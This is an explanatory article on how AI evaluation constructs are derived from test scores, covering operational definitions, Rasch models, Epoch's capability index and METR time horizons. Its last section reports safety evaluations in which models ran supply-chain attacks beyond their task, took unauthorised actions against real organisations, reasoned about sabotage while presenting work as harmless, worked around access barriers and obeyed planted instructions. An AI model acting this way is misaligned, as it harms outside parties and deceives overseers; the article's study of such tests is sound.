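# How AI evaluation constructs are defined through test results, and whether they add content beyond those results

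## What does it mean to define a construct by test results?

In AI evaluation, a construct is a property, such as reasoning ability or sycophancy, that evaluators attribute to a model based on tests because they cannot observe it directly. Evaluators often define such a term by naming a set of tests and a rule for scoring them. Physicists and psychologists were already arguing over such definitions in the 1920s, and AI evaluators have taken much of their vocabulary from that argument.

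Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 arithmetic problems, checks the answers against a key and reports a score of 80%. Readers could naturally take this to mean either that the model got 80% of these problems right or that it can do arithmetic. Anyone with the answer sheet can verify the first claim, and the model's later performance can't make it false. The second claim is vaguer, because it doesn't specify how many mistakes a model can make and still count as able to do arithmetic. It also implies much more about what the model can do, so someone who accepts it will expect the model to add up an invoice that wasn't in the test.

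A percentage alone may not show which reading the evaluator intends. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers statistical methods for distinguishing these claims. NIST's *New Report*, which presents the work, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy must also account for chance in which questions were included.

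### Items, scores and constructs

An item is a single task that a test-taker can pass or fail. A test battery is a set of items together with the rule that turns the answers into a score. What AI researchers call a benchmark is a standardised battery, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists its parts as curated datasets, specific tasks and success metrics chosen in advance. Under the simplest scoring rule, the evaluator writes $y_i = 1$ if the model passes item $i$ and $y_i = 0$ if it fails, and averages over the $n$ items:

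$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

An average score leaves out information contained in the individual test results. NIST reports that a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one consisting of word problems about small tables and the other of logical statements to judge valid or invalid. Compared with the logic task, the models' results on the table problems were more consistent when the same question was repeated but varied more from one question to the next. An evaluator who reports this difference adds information to the average score, but that information still comes entirely from the recorded outcomes.

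Most constructs in AI evaluation are either capabilities or propensities. A capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do when it has several options. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes a similar distinction. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive allocation but produce worse ones whenever age or gender is involved, because it favours certain groups. A capability test that left out age and gender would miss this propensity.

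The same paper defines a capability as a latent (unobserved) property that explains and predicts success across tasks. This definition makes a capability more than a score, since an average of past results cannot explain those results. Evaluators can also choose other definitions. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluators need an explicit theory of capability, notes that classical test theory reports average performance, whereas some rival models estimate mastery of skills that the researcher has specified. The resulting constructs are not directly comparable, even if evaluators call both of them "capability". *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) holds that most of the capabilities evaluators target are theoretical properties that have to be inferred, because no benchmark can capture them straightforwardly.

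### Bridgman's operations and Boring's tests

An operational definition defines a term by the procedure used to measure it. Operationalism is the much stronger view that the term means no more than that procedure. The American physicist Percy Bridgman (1927) gave the classic statement of this view in *The Logic of Modern Physics*.

Relativity theory had shaken Bridgman. Physicists had assumed that whether two events happen at the same time is a fact about the events alone. Einstein looked at how anyone would establish this and found that the procedure involves an observer, so the answer may depend on how the observer is moving. Bridgman thought a sufficiently careful physicist could have seen this possibility beforehand by attending to what people do when they judge simultaneity. He therefore proposed defining concepts by actions instead of supposed properties.

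Bridgman's model case was length. To find the length of a house lot, a person lays a rod along it, marks where the far end falls, moves the rod up to the mark, and counts how many times the rod fits, taking precautions about temperature, magnetism and so on. Bridgman held that settling these steps also settles the meaning of "length", because "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, absolute time, which Newton had described as flowing evenly without regard to anything external, is meaningless and not merely false, since every way of measuring time is relative. A concept also has no meaning where no procedure can be applied, and Bridgman counted statements about such cases as extrapolations that only future experiments could justify.

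Applied to the arithmetic test, the thesis makes "arithmetic ability" a name for presenting these 100 problems and counting the correct answers. Few people have been willing to go that far. B. F. Skinner, in *The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms*, objected that nobody could take the word "synonymous" literally or had an equally explicit replacement for it. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that the sentence went too far when taken out of context, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009).

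Scientists kept using operational definitions after operationalism declined as a doctrine. In his experiments, the psychologist Edward Tolman defined hunger as time since the last feeding because he needed something he could control, but he didn't deny that hunger is a feeling. The philosopher Uljana Feest, whom the Encyclopedia quotes, reads definitions like Tolman's as partial and temporary. The scientist states which observable signs she will use for now and leaves the rest of the meaning open. Much AI evaluation fits that description, and an evaluator can define "reasoning" by a battery of tests without being an operationalist.

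In 1923, four years before Bridgman's book, the psychologist Edwin Boring gave psychology its own slogan when he defined intelligence as "what the tests test" in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*. Psychologists testing recruits for the US Army had earlier put the average "mental age" of Americans at about fourteen, which alarmed the public. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) warned that an intelligence test is not a measure like a foot rule, because people have learned to isolate length and weight wherever they occur, but not intelligence.

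In context, the remark is a starting point, though it looks circular when read alone. Boring called the definition narrow and meant it to hold only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". He then described what observation had already added. Whole intelligence tests agree fairly well with one another, while the separate parts of a battery, such as arithmetic or verbal relations, agree less well among themselves. He explained this by saying that every part involves a "common factor" together with some special ability. The common factor, he suggested, is like power in physics, and a special ability is like a machine that uses the power.

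If that comparison is a figure of speech, it adds nothing to the correlations. If Boring meant it literally, he was claiming that intelligence causes performance, and that claim could be wrong even if every correlation is correct.

### Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

The psychologists MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) later proposed names for the two possibilities. A term is an intervening variable if it only abstracts from observed relationships, and a hypothetical construct if it supposes an entity or process that nobody has observed. Electrical resistance is an intervening variable, because stating a wire's resistance is the same as stating how much current a given voltage will produce in it. An electron is a hypothetical construct because it is supposed to be a thing, and statements about electrons mean more than the observations that support them.

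MacCorquodale and Meehl gave three marks of an intervening variable. Every word in its definition can be reduced to empirical laws. Claims that use the term are true if and only if those laws are true. Its numerical value comes from grouping terms in the equations that express the laws, with no further inference. A hypothetical construct has none of these marks, and the truth of the laws is necessary but not sufficient for the truth of claims about it. For example, a physicist can use the hypothesis that a gas consists of tiny colliding particles to derive the law that pressure times volume stays constant at a fixed temperature, but cannot derive the particles from that law.

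Their main worked example is habit strength, a quantity in Clark Hull's theory of learning. Hull wrote it, in slightly simplified notation, as

$$H = M\,(1-e^{-kw})\;e^{-jt}\;e^{-ut'}\,(1-e^{-iN})$$

where $w$ is the amount of reward, $t$ the delay before it, $t'$ the time gap between stimulus and response, and $N$ the number of rewarded trials; the other letters are constants. An experimenter can observe all four quantities. Does habit strength really exist? On this definition, the question only asks whether the strength of the animal's response depends on the four quantities as the equation states. A critic who accepts the data has no room left to reject the concept. She may dislike the grouping, and MacCorquodale and Meehl counted 15 other sets of intervening variables that would do equally well, but the only ground for choosing among them is convenience.

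Saying that habit strength is also a state of the animal's nervous system adds a claim that may be false even if the equation holds perfectly. MacCorquodale and Meehl called this addition "surplus meaning", a phrase they took from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. They accepted surplus meaning in general, since physics could not do without it, but objected to theorists who introduce it without saying so. For example, a text may introduce "libido" as a general term for sexual needs and later describe it as something that flows, meets a dam and changes into anxiety. The theorist then has to explain what in the nervous system could behave like a fluid, even though anatomy shows no channels for it to flow through.

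The average score $S$ on the arithmetic test meets all three criteria for an intervening variable. An evaluator who adds that the model has learned a procedure for carrying digits is proposing a hypothetical construct, because a model that had only memorized the sums could give the same 80 correct answers.

MacCorquodale and Meehl took induction for granted. The laws that an intervening variable summarises are general, so the resistance of a wire covers voltages that nobody has applied to it. A score, however, covers only the items in the battery, so an evaluator who reports generalized accuracy has gone beyond the recorded outcomes, though without supposing anything hidden inside the model. Using several procedures to define one term also adds a factual claim, namely that the procedures agree. Experimenters can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits or by the deflection of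 a needle, and the two methods do give the same answer, but no definition could guarantee that. Defining "reasoning" by two different batteries likewise assumes that their results agree.

### Definition, evidence and convention

When an evaluator writes that a test battery "defines" a construct, she may mean that it fixes what the word means, that it provides evidence of a property, or that people have agreed to use it for some purpose. Writers often fail to distinguish these meanings, which have different consequences when someone challenges the battery.

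If the test battery defines "arithmetic ability," the term is just another name for the score, and it makes no sense to complain that the test measures something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Donald Gillies criticized extreme operationalism on the grounds that it makes any method that defines its concept automatically valid, by convention or even tautology.

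If we treat the same 100 problems as evidence, the complaint makes sense again, because arithmetic ability then has a meaning of its own and the problems are one fallible way to learn about it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) had such cases in mind when they wrote that psychologists must investigate construct validity (the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct) wherever no accepted criterion is entirely adequate to define the quality. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a text on AI measurement, is more demanding. It requires that the construct exist independently of the measurement and that differences in the construct cause the differences in scores.

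A convention works differently again. A firm looking for a bookkeeping assistant might decide to call any model that scores 80% or more "numerate" and to consider only those models. That rule is neither true nor false. It can be wasteful or set the threshold badly, and the firm can change it without admitting it was wrong about the models. A convention also doesn't capture everything a word means. The Encyclopedia observes that even if the whole world agreed to define length by the standard metre in Paris, people would still mean much more by "length" than that. Boring's remark is worded as a definition, but its proviso about further observation makes it closer to a convention for starting an inquiry.

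An argument becomes confused when a writer switches from defining a construct by a test to treating the test result as evidence for the construct. Suppose an evaluator defines "reasoning" as success on a set of puzzles, then cites a high score as evidence that a model reasons. When a critic objects that the puzzles were in the training data, the evaluator replies that reasoning just is success on the puzzles. This reply protects her claim only by making it a restatement of the score, so the score can't be evidence for it.

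The underlying question is whether ascribing a construct to a model asserts anything that the results of the defining tests do not already entail. On the summary view it does not, because the construct is shorthand for those results. On the opposing view the claim has further content, which might concern untested items, behaviour in other settings, or whatever inside the model produces the answers. If so, two evaluators who agree on every recorded outcome can still disagree about the model, and one of them may be wrong, whereas on the summary view they can only differ over words.

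## How are capability constructs computed from test results?

Whether a capability claim goes beyond the test results depends partly on how the capability is computed. Averaging the results requires few assumptions, while fitting an equation to them adds the assumption that the equation is correct. Every method involves some conventions, such as which items to include, and most also rely on assumptions that further tests could refute.

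### What benchmark builders report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models to see how their builders get from a named ability to a score. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 of them.

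For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key. The phenomenon is the construct, and the task and metric make up the test battery.

About 22% of the articles did not define the construct. Among the articles that did, the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions contested, meaning that the phenomenon, such as harmlessness, has many possible definitions or no clear one. Therefore, only about four in ten articles gave a widely accepted definition.

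Many builders also chose items because they were easy to get, which is called convenience sampling. Of the builders, 12.3% relied on it entirely and another 27.0% in part. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined range of tasks. The source of the items limits what a score can show. For instance, exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's success on them wouldn't predict its success with larger numbers. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

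These counts involve judgement, especially about which definitions are contested. Two reviewers who coded a random sample of 46 articles agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Even so, nearly half of the articles offered no evidence that the benchmark measures its construct. Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities.

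### Averages and best-of-several scores

To compute an average score, an evaluator has to decide which items to use, what counts as a pass and how much weight each item gets. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) made these choices in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. For each task scored on a continuous scale, they set a pass mark to represent human performance. Some tasks belonged to families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model's results within a family tend to be correlated. To stop large families from dominating the average, they divided each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so sixteen crossword tasks count as much as four unrelated tasks.

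These choices are conventions. Once an evaluator has made them, she can get the average wrong only through a mistake, such as a faulty answer key or a crashed run. If she uses the average to predict results on other items, she is more likely to be wrong, especially if she picked the test items for convenience.

Language models add a complication, because the same model may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. Let $p$ be the model's chance of passing an item on a single run. The average over many runs estimates $p$. An evaluator can instead give the model $k$ attempts and count the item as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of that is

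$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 10% chance per run would therefore solve the item 57% of the time if it had eight attempts.

The average score suits a claim about how often a user should expect success, while the best score from several attempts suits a claim about whether the model can succeed at all. Bean and colleagues mention an experiment with repeated trials in which the highest scores came from answers that the models rarely produced, so the models could do those tasks but usually didn't. But allowing many attempts also makes lucky success more likely. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that guesses at random averages 25%, but it would score 90% if only the best of eight attempts at each question counted.

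Two models with the same average score can have different best-of-several scores, which count an item as solved if any attempt passes. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of passing each item on any attempt, while another always passes half of the items and always fails the rest. Both average 50%, but with eight attempts per item, the first would be expected to solve more than 99% of the items, while the second would still solve 50%.

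METR's data suggest that AI models' results are fairly consistent when they repeat a task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They first assumed that a model's chance of success depends only on how long the task takes people, and that repeated runs are independent. Under those assumptions, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. An evaluator who calculates a best-of-eight score from average success rates, without checking how passes and failures cluster, is therefore likely to overestimate it.

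Evaluators may also try several prompts on a whole battery and report the highest score. This is a simple form of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or training to bring out a behaviour in a test. Trying several prompts is reasonable because a badly worded one can hide an ability, but chance also inflates the highest score. Suppose ten prompts work equally well, and each gives the model an independent 50% chance on each of 100 problems. The highest of the ten scores will average about 58% through luck alone. The evaluator can check whether the winning prompt is better by running it on new problems, where a prompt that was only lucky would score about 50%.

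### The Rasch model

An average depends on how hard the items are, so nobody can compare 60% on one battery with 60% on another without knowing the difficulty of both. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that address this by estimating a test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together. Its simplest member takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. The probability that a test-taker of ability $\theta$ passes an item of difficulty $b$ is

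$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

The predicted chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. A language model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. Adding five to every ability and difficulty would leave these percentages unchanged, so the zero point is a convention.

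Evaluators cannot observe abilities or difficulties. They start with a table of passes and failures and look for the values that make the table most probable. Suppose an evaluator already has the difficulties $b_i$, and let $y_i$ again be 1 for a pass on item $i$ and 0 for a failure. The logarithm of the probability of the model's answers is

$$\log L(\theta) = \theta\sum_i y_i \;-\; \sum_i y_i b_i \;-\; \sum_i \log\left(1+e^{\theta-b_i}\right)$$

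The evaluator chooses the $\theta$ that makes this as large as possible. The middle term doesn't contain $\theta$, and the last term doesn't contain the answers. The answers can therefore affect the estimate only through $\sum_i y_i$, which is simply the number of correct answers. Calling that number $r$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r = \sum_i \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b_i)}}$$

The estimated ability is the value of $\theta$ at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. For the items of difficulty 0, 1 and 2, a model with two passes gets an estimate of about 1.80, whether it failed the hardest item or the easiest. A model with one pass gets about 0.20. A model that passes all three has no finite estimate, because increasing $\theta$ always improves the fit to its answers.

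When every model takes the same items, Rasch abilities rank the models in the same order as their numbers of correct answers. For ranking, then, someone who holds the summary view can treat ability as just a rescaled score. But the Rasch equation also has consequences that the scores alone don't have.

One prediction of the Rasch equation concerns which items a model fails. Among models that pass exactly two of the three items, the equation implies that 67% fail the hardest item, 24% fail the middle one and 9% fail the easiest. These percentages hold at every level of ability, because $\theta$ cancels out once the number of passes is fixed. If an evaluator tested hundreds of models and found that half of those with two passes had failed the supposedly easiest item, she would have to give up the equation for this battery. Perhaps the items draw on separate skills, so that an item that is easy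 for a model with a lot of coding practice is hard for one without it.

The equation also implies that the choice of items should affect the estimate only by chance. To check this, an evaluator can split a battery into an easier and a harder half and estimate each model's ability from each half. If some models look much stronger on one half than on the other, a single number doesn't describe their ability. If the two estimates agree, the evaluator has reason to compare models that took different items, which raw scores don't allow.

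These methods do not show what produces a system's answers. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) objects that evaluators who use them usually infer an ability from patterns of performance without an independent account of what causes success. A related objection is that it is circular to explain performance by an ability inferred from that same performance.

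### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses a similar equation to combine whole benchmarks. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, so the tests that separated the models of 2023 can't separate those of 2026, and many pairs of models have never taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They suppose that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

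$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, this is the Rasch equation with a benchmark in place of an item. Ho and colleagues worked with average scores because builders of many benchmarks don't publish results for single questions.

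Benchmarks can be placed on a common scale if some models have been tested on more than one of them. Suppose benchmarks A and B have no questions in common and both have a slope of 1. An older model scores 50% on A and 27% on B, so B is one unit harder than A. A newer model has been tested only on B and scores 50%, so its capability is one unit above the older model's. The equation predicts that the newer model would score 73% on A, which anyone can check by running it on A.

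The real calculation fits all the models and benchmarks at once, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, since those do little to connect the other models and benchmarks.

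The equation fits equally well if all the capabilities and difficulties rise by the same amount, or if they all double while the slopes halve, so the scale needs two conventions. Ho and colleagues fixed it by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The equation then gives GPT-4 about 83% on WinoGrande and GPT-5 about 93%. Epoch AI rescales the numbers for its public index. In September 2026, its page *GPT-6 Astra* put that OpenAI model at 167 and GPT-5 at 150.

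The evaluator also chooses the benchmarks, and this choice affects the result more than the choice of scale does. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The index also depends on how builders group questions into benchmarks. If somebody splits a benchmark into two similar halves, its questions count about twice as much in the index, even though no model's answers have changed.

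The assumption that one number per model is enough could turn out false. Ho and colleagues say it isn't strictly true, but they adopted it for simplicity. They checked it by comparing predicted scores with actual ones. On average, the equation accounted for 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% for those with more than 25.

Some of the equation's errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted, and several Claude models scored lower. A company that needs help with code could therefore choose badly if it relied on the index alone. The index adds content beyond the existing test results in the sense that it predicts scores nobody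 has yet collected, and some of those predictions fail. How far one factor can explain many benchmarks is still disputed. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied two standard tests to recent models and got conflicting results.

### METR's time horizon

METR expresses a model's ability in human working time. If a model has a 50% time horizon of one hour, METR expects it to succeed on half of the test tasks that take skilled people an hour. METR does not include the time the model itself spends in the calculation.

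METR's original task suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 took from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven were machine learning research problems, which METR rated at eight hours each. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity made timed attempts at most of the tasks. METR used the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's human time, so a task that one person solves in 30 minutes and another in two hours counts as a one-hour task. METR's researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks that had no human baseline.

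Each model attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted the following curve to its results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes people, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same form as the Rasch equation, with $\log h$ as the ability and $\log t$ as the difficulty. But the difficulty comes from timing people rather than from the models' own answers, so it stays the same whichever models attempt the task.

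#### A worked example

On the original suite, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points fix the whole curve. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so

$$\beta=\frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)}=\frac{1.386}{2.371}\approx 0.585$$

For a task that takes a person one hour, the curve then gives

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.585\,\ln(289/60)}}\approx 0.71$$

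This 71% is an inference from the logistic form, not a METR measurement, and would be wrong if the true curve had a different shape. The same slope implies that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third, which puts eight-hour tasks at roughly 43%.

A model's 50% horizon alone doesn't determine how often it succeeds on shorter tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that earlier models' 50% horizons were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio is almost eleven. A model with the same 50% horizon as Opus 4.5 but an 80% horizon one fifth that long would succeed on about 80% of one-hour tasks, making it noticeably more reliable than Opus 4.5 on short tasks.

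The difference in slopes may be partly noise. A METR researcher tried a version of the equation in which all models share one slope. Nguyen and Fithian found that this version predicted held-out results better than separate slopes did on 11 of 12 measures. When models share a slope and are tested on the same tasks, a model's horizon depends only on its weighted number of successes, for the same reason as in the Rasch model.

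#### Whose time, and which success rate

METR uses a 50% success level for its headline time horizon, but nothing about the model makes that level the correct choice. If METR had chosen 80% instead, Claude Opus 4.5's headline horizon would have been 27 minutes.

A model's time horizon also depends heavily on whose work is timed. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the maintainers of one of METR's code repositories on issues that had come up in real work. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates on these issues were consistent with the contractors' times, so a horizon based on maintainers' times would be several times shorter for this kind of work.

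A model with a two-hour horizon hasn't been shown to match a professional who has two hours. METR paid its professionals for up to eight hours per task, but when Kwa and colleagues calculated the professionals' horizon in the same way as the models', it came to about 1.5 hours. They consider this figure artificially low, because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to another task.

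#### What could be false about a time horizon

The time-horizon calculation makes sense only if models do worse on tasks that take people longer. They do on METR's software tasks, but the link can be weak elsewhere. METR had acknowledged that its original suite covered only software and research work, and its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other fields. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks and questioned whether the horizon was a sound measure there. One can still calculate a horizon in such a case, but it is of very little use for predicting which tasks the model will complete.

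METR's curve also requires that a task's difficulty for models rise steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this requirement and estimated the shape from the data. They found that difficulty rose roughly in a straight line over most of the range but barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with a much smaller improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

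By the point estimates, their curves predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction barely changes those models' horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with the abilities from their own Rasch-type analysis, which don't depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, the two series matched almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). METR's horizons were closer to these abilities than to Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have been estimating Rasch ability without intending to. If so, METR's chart can be a good record of which models are more capable and by how much, and still be partly wrong about how long a task each model can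 complete, because only the task lengths depend on the human-time scale.

#### The latest values

METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a revised suite of 228 tasks, in January 2026. Experts estimated how long humans take on 29% of the tasks because METR had no valid measurements for them. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on this suite was 320 minutes, about half an hour longer than on the previous suite, even though the model had not changed. In March, a correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

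METR's chart ends in May 2026 with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon METR estimated to be at least 16 hours. METR keeps its current figures in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. In June, it published three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not regard them as robust.

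## How are propensity constructs computed from test results?

The methods for computing capabilities start from a table of passes and failures. Many propensities have no answer key from which to build such a table. A model that recommends a savings account over shares may be showing risk aversion, but it hasn't made a mistake. Some behaviours are also so rare that hundreds of test runs may never produce them. How often a behaviour appears also depends on the situations the evaluator chooses, since a model that never gets a chance to deceive anyone will have a deception rate of zero.

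Propensity items have no answer key, so *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* uses a method from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, who give each item a range of acceptable propensity levels. They place a model on a scale from −3 to +3 and expect it to pass an item if its level falls within that item's range and nothing else about the item prevents it from passing. Suppose the range for one item on risk aversion is −3 to +1 and the range for another is −1 to +3. A reckless model at −2 passes only the first item, a very cautious model at +2 passes only the second, and both score 50%. The ability estimate in the Rasch model depends only on the number of passes, but here the evaluator also needs to know which items the model passed.

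Evaluators who test for dangerous behaviour usually do something simpler and count how often it happens.

### Rates over a set of scenarios

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published rates for one such behaviour, supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's programs rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

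AISI counted a run if the model completed such an attack on software outside the scope of its task. OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes the set-up. The model faced a difficult cybersecurity challenge, previous attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every response from the outside world, so no attack could reach a real system. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity. Runs counted regardless of the model's motive, so the count leaves open whether such conduct should be called something like "scheming".

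The rate depends on which attacks the evaluator counts. Astra often requested permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never requested permission. If the evaluator excluded attacks that followed such a reply, Astra's rate would be lower and Sol's would not change.

The wording of the task matters too. OpenAI's card reports 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12%, for Astra when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was in scope. AISI later published a rate of 29.2% for the same model in the same kind of simulation. Changes in the scenarios or in the counting rule could explain the gap, so a reader comparing Astra with another model needs to know which version of the test the other model was given.

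Evaluators also have to choose what to count. In another AISI exercise, agents reached the live internet during a cybersecurity test. AISI catalogued 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs. The rate is therefore 8.2% if evaluators count runs, or about 16 per hundred runs if they count actions. Neither figure is the rate of any one model, because the runs covered several models and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions.

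The choice of denominator can matter even more. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work to users as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These percentages cover only cases where the earlier history already contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview could therefore have a rate of 65% and still sabotage very little of its work.

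### How the mix of scenarios can reverse a ranking

When a test contains several types of scenario, the overall rate is a weighted average. If $r_{m,s}$ is how often model $m$ shows the behaviour in scenarios of type $s$, and $w_s$ is the share of the test that consists of such scenarios, then

$$R_m=\sum_s w_s\,r_{m,s}$$

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare how often two models falsely claim to have finished a task. Some of the tasks are impossible and the rest are ordinary.

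| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims on impossible tasks | 40% | 15% |
| False claims on ordinary tasks | 2% | 10% |
| Overall, if half the tasks are impossible | 21% | 12.5% |
| Overall, if a tenth of the tasks are impossible | 5.8% | 10.5% |

Model A makes false claims more often with the even mix, but Model B does when few tasks are impossible. Their rates are equal when about 24% of the tasks are impossible, so the ranking reverses at that point even though neither model has changed. An evaluator could avoid the problem by reporting the rate for each type of task separately. The ranking would also be the same for any mix if one model had the lower rate on both types.

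Astra and Sol are a real example of models whose ranking depends on the test. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test from the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and added a second, off-limits target where a model could get an answer. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the off-limits target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In AISI's simulation, the models also had hard cybersecurity problems, the usual safeguards off, and an opportunity to go out of bounds, but Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol.

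OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and most of its tests support this. In one test, the models ran into a barrier such as an access error while doing office work. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another, the models found a message board with instructions to misbehave, which Sol followed in 52% of samples and Astra in none.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this pattern should worry readers. It says Astra's lead is enormous on narrow tests but only two- or threefold in realistic work settings, and takes this as a sign that OpenAI trained away particular failures without fixing their cause. The evidence for this is weaker than the post suggests. In the realistic work settings, the rate of harmful outcomes was 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol when the models had a policy telling them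 when to ask for confirmation. Without the policy, the rates were 3.4% and 18.8%, more than a fivefold difference. The post also describes minor misbehaviour in simulated coding work as about equally common in both models, but OpenAI's figures are 13.62% for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. OpenAI adds that it built several of the tests after Astra's training had finished and did not train the model on imitations of the hacking test. Still, none of this explains why Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's simulation.

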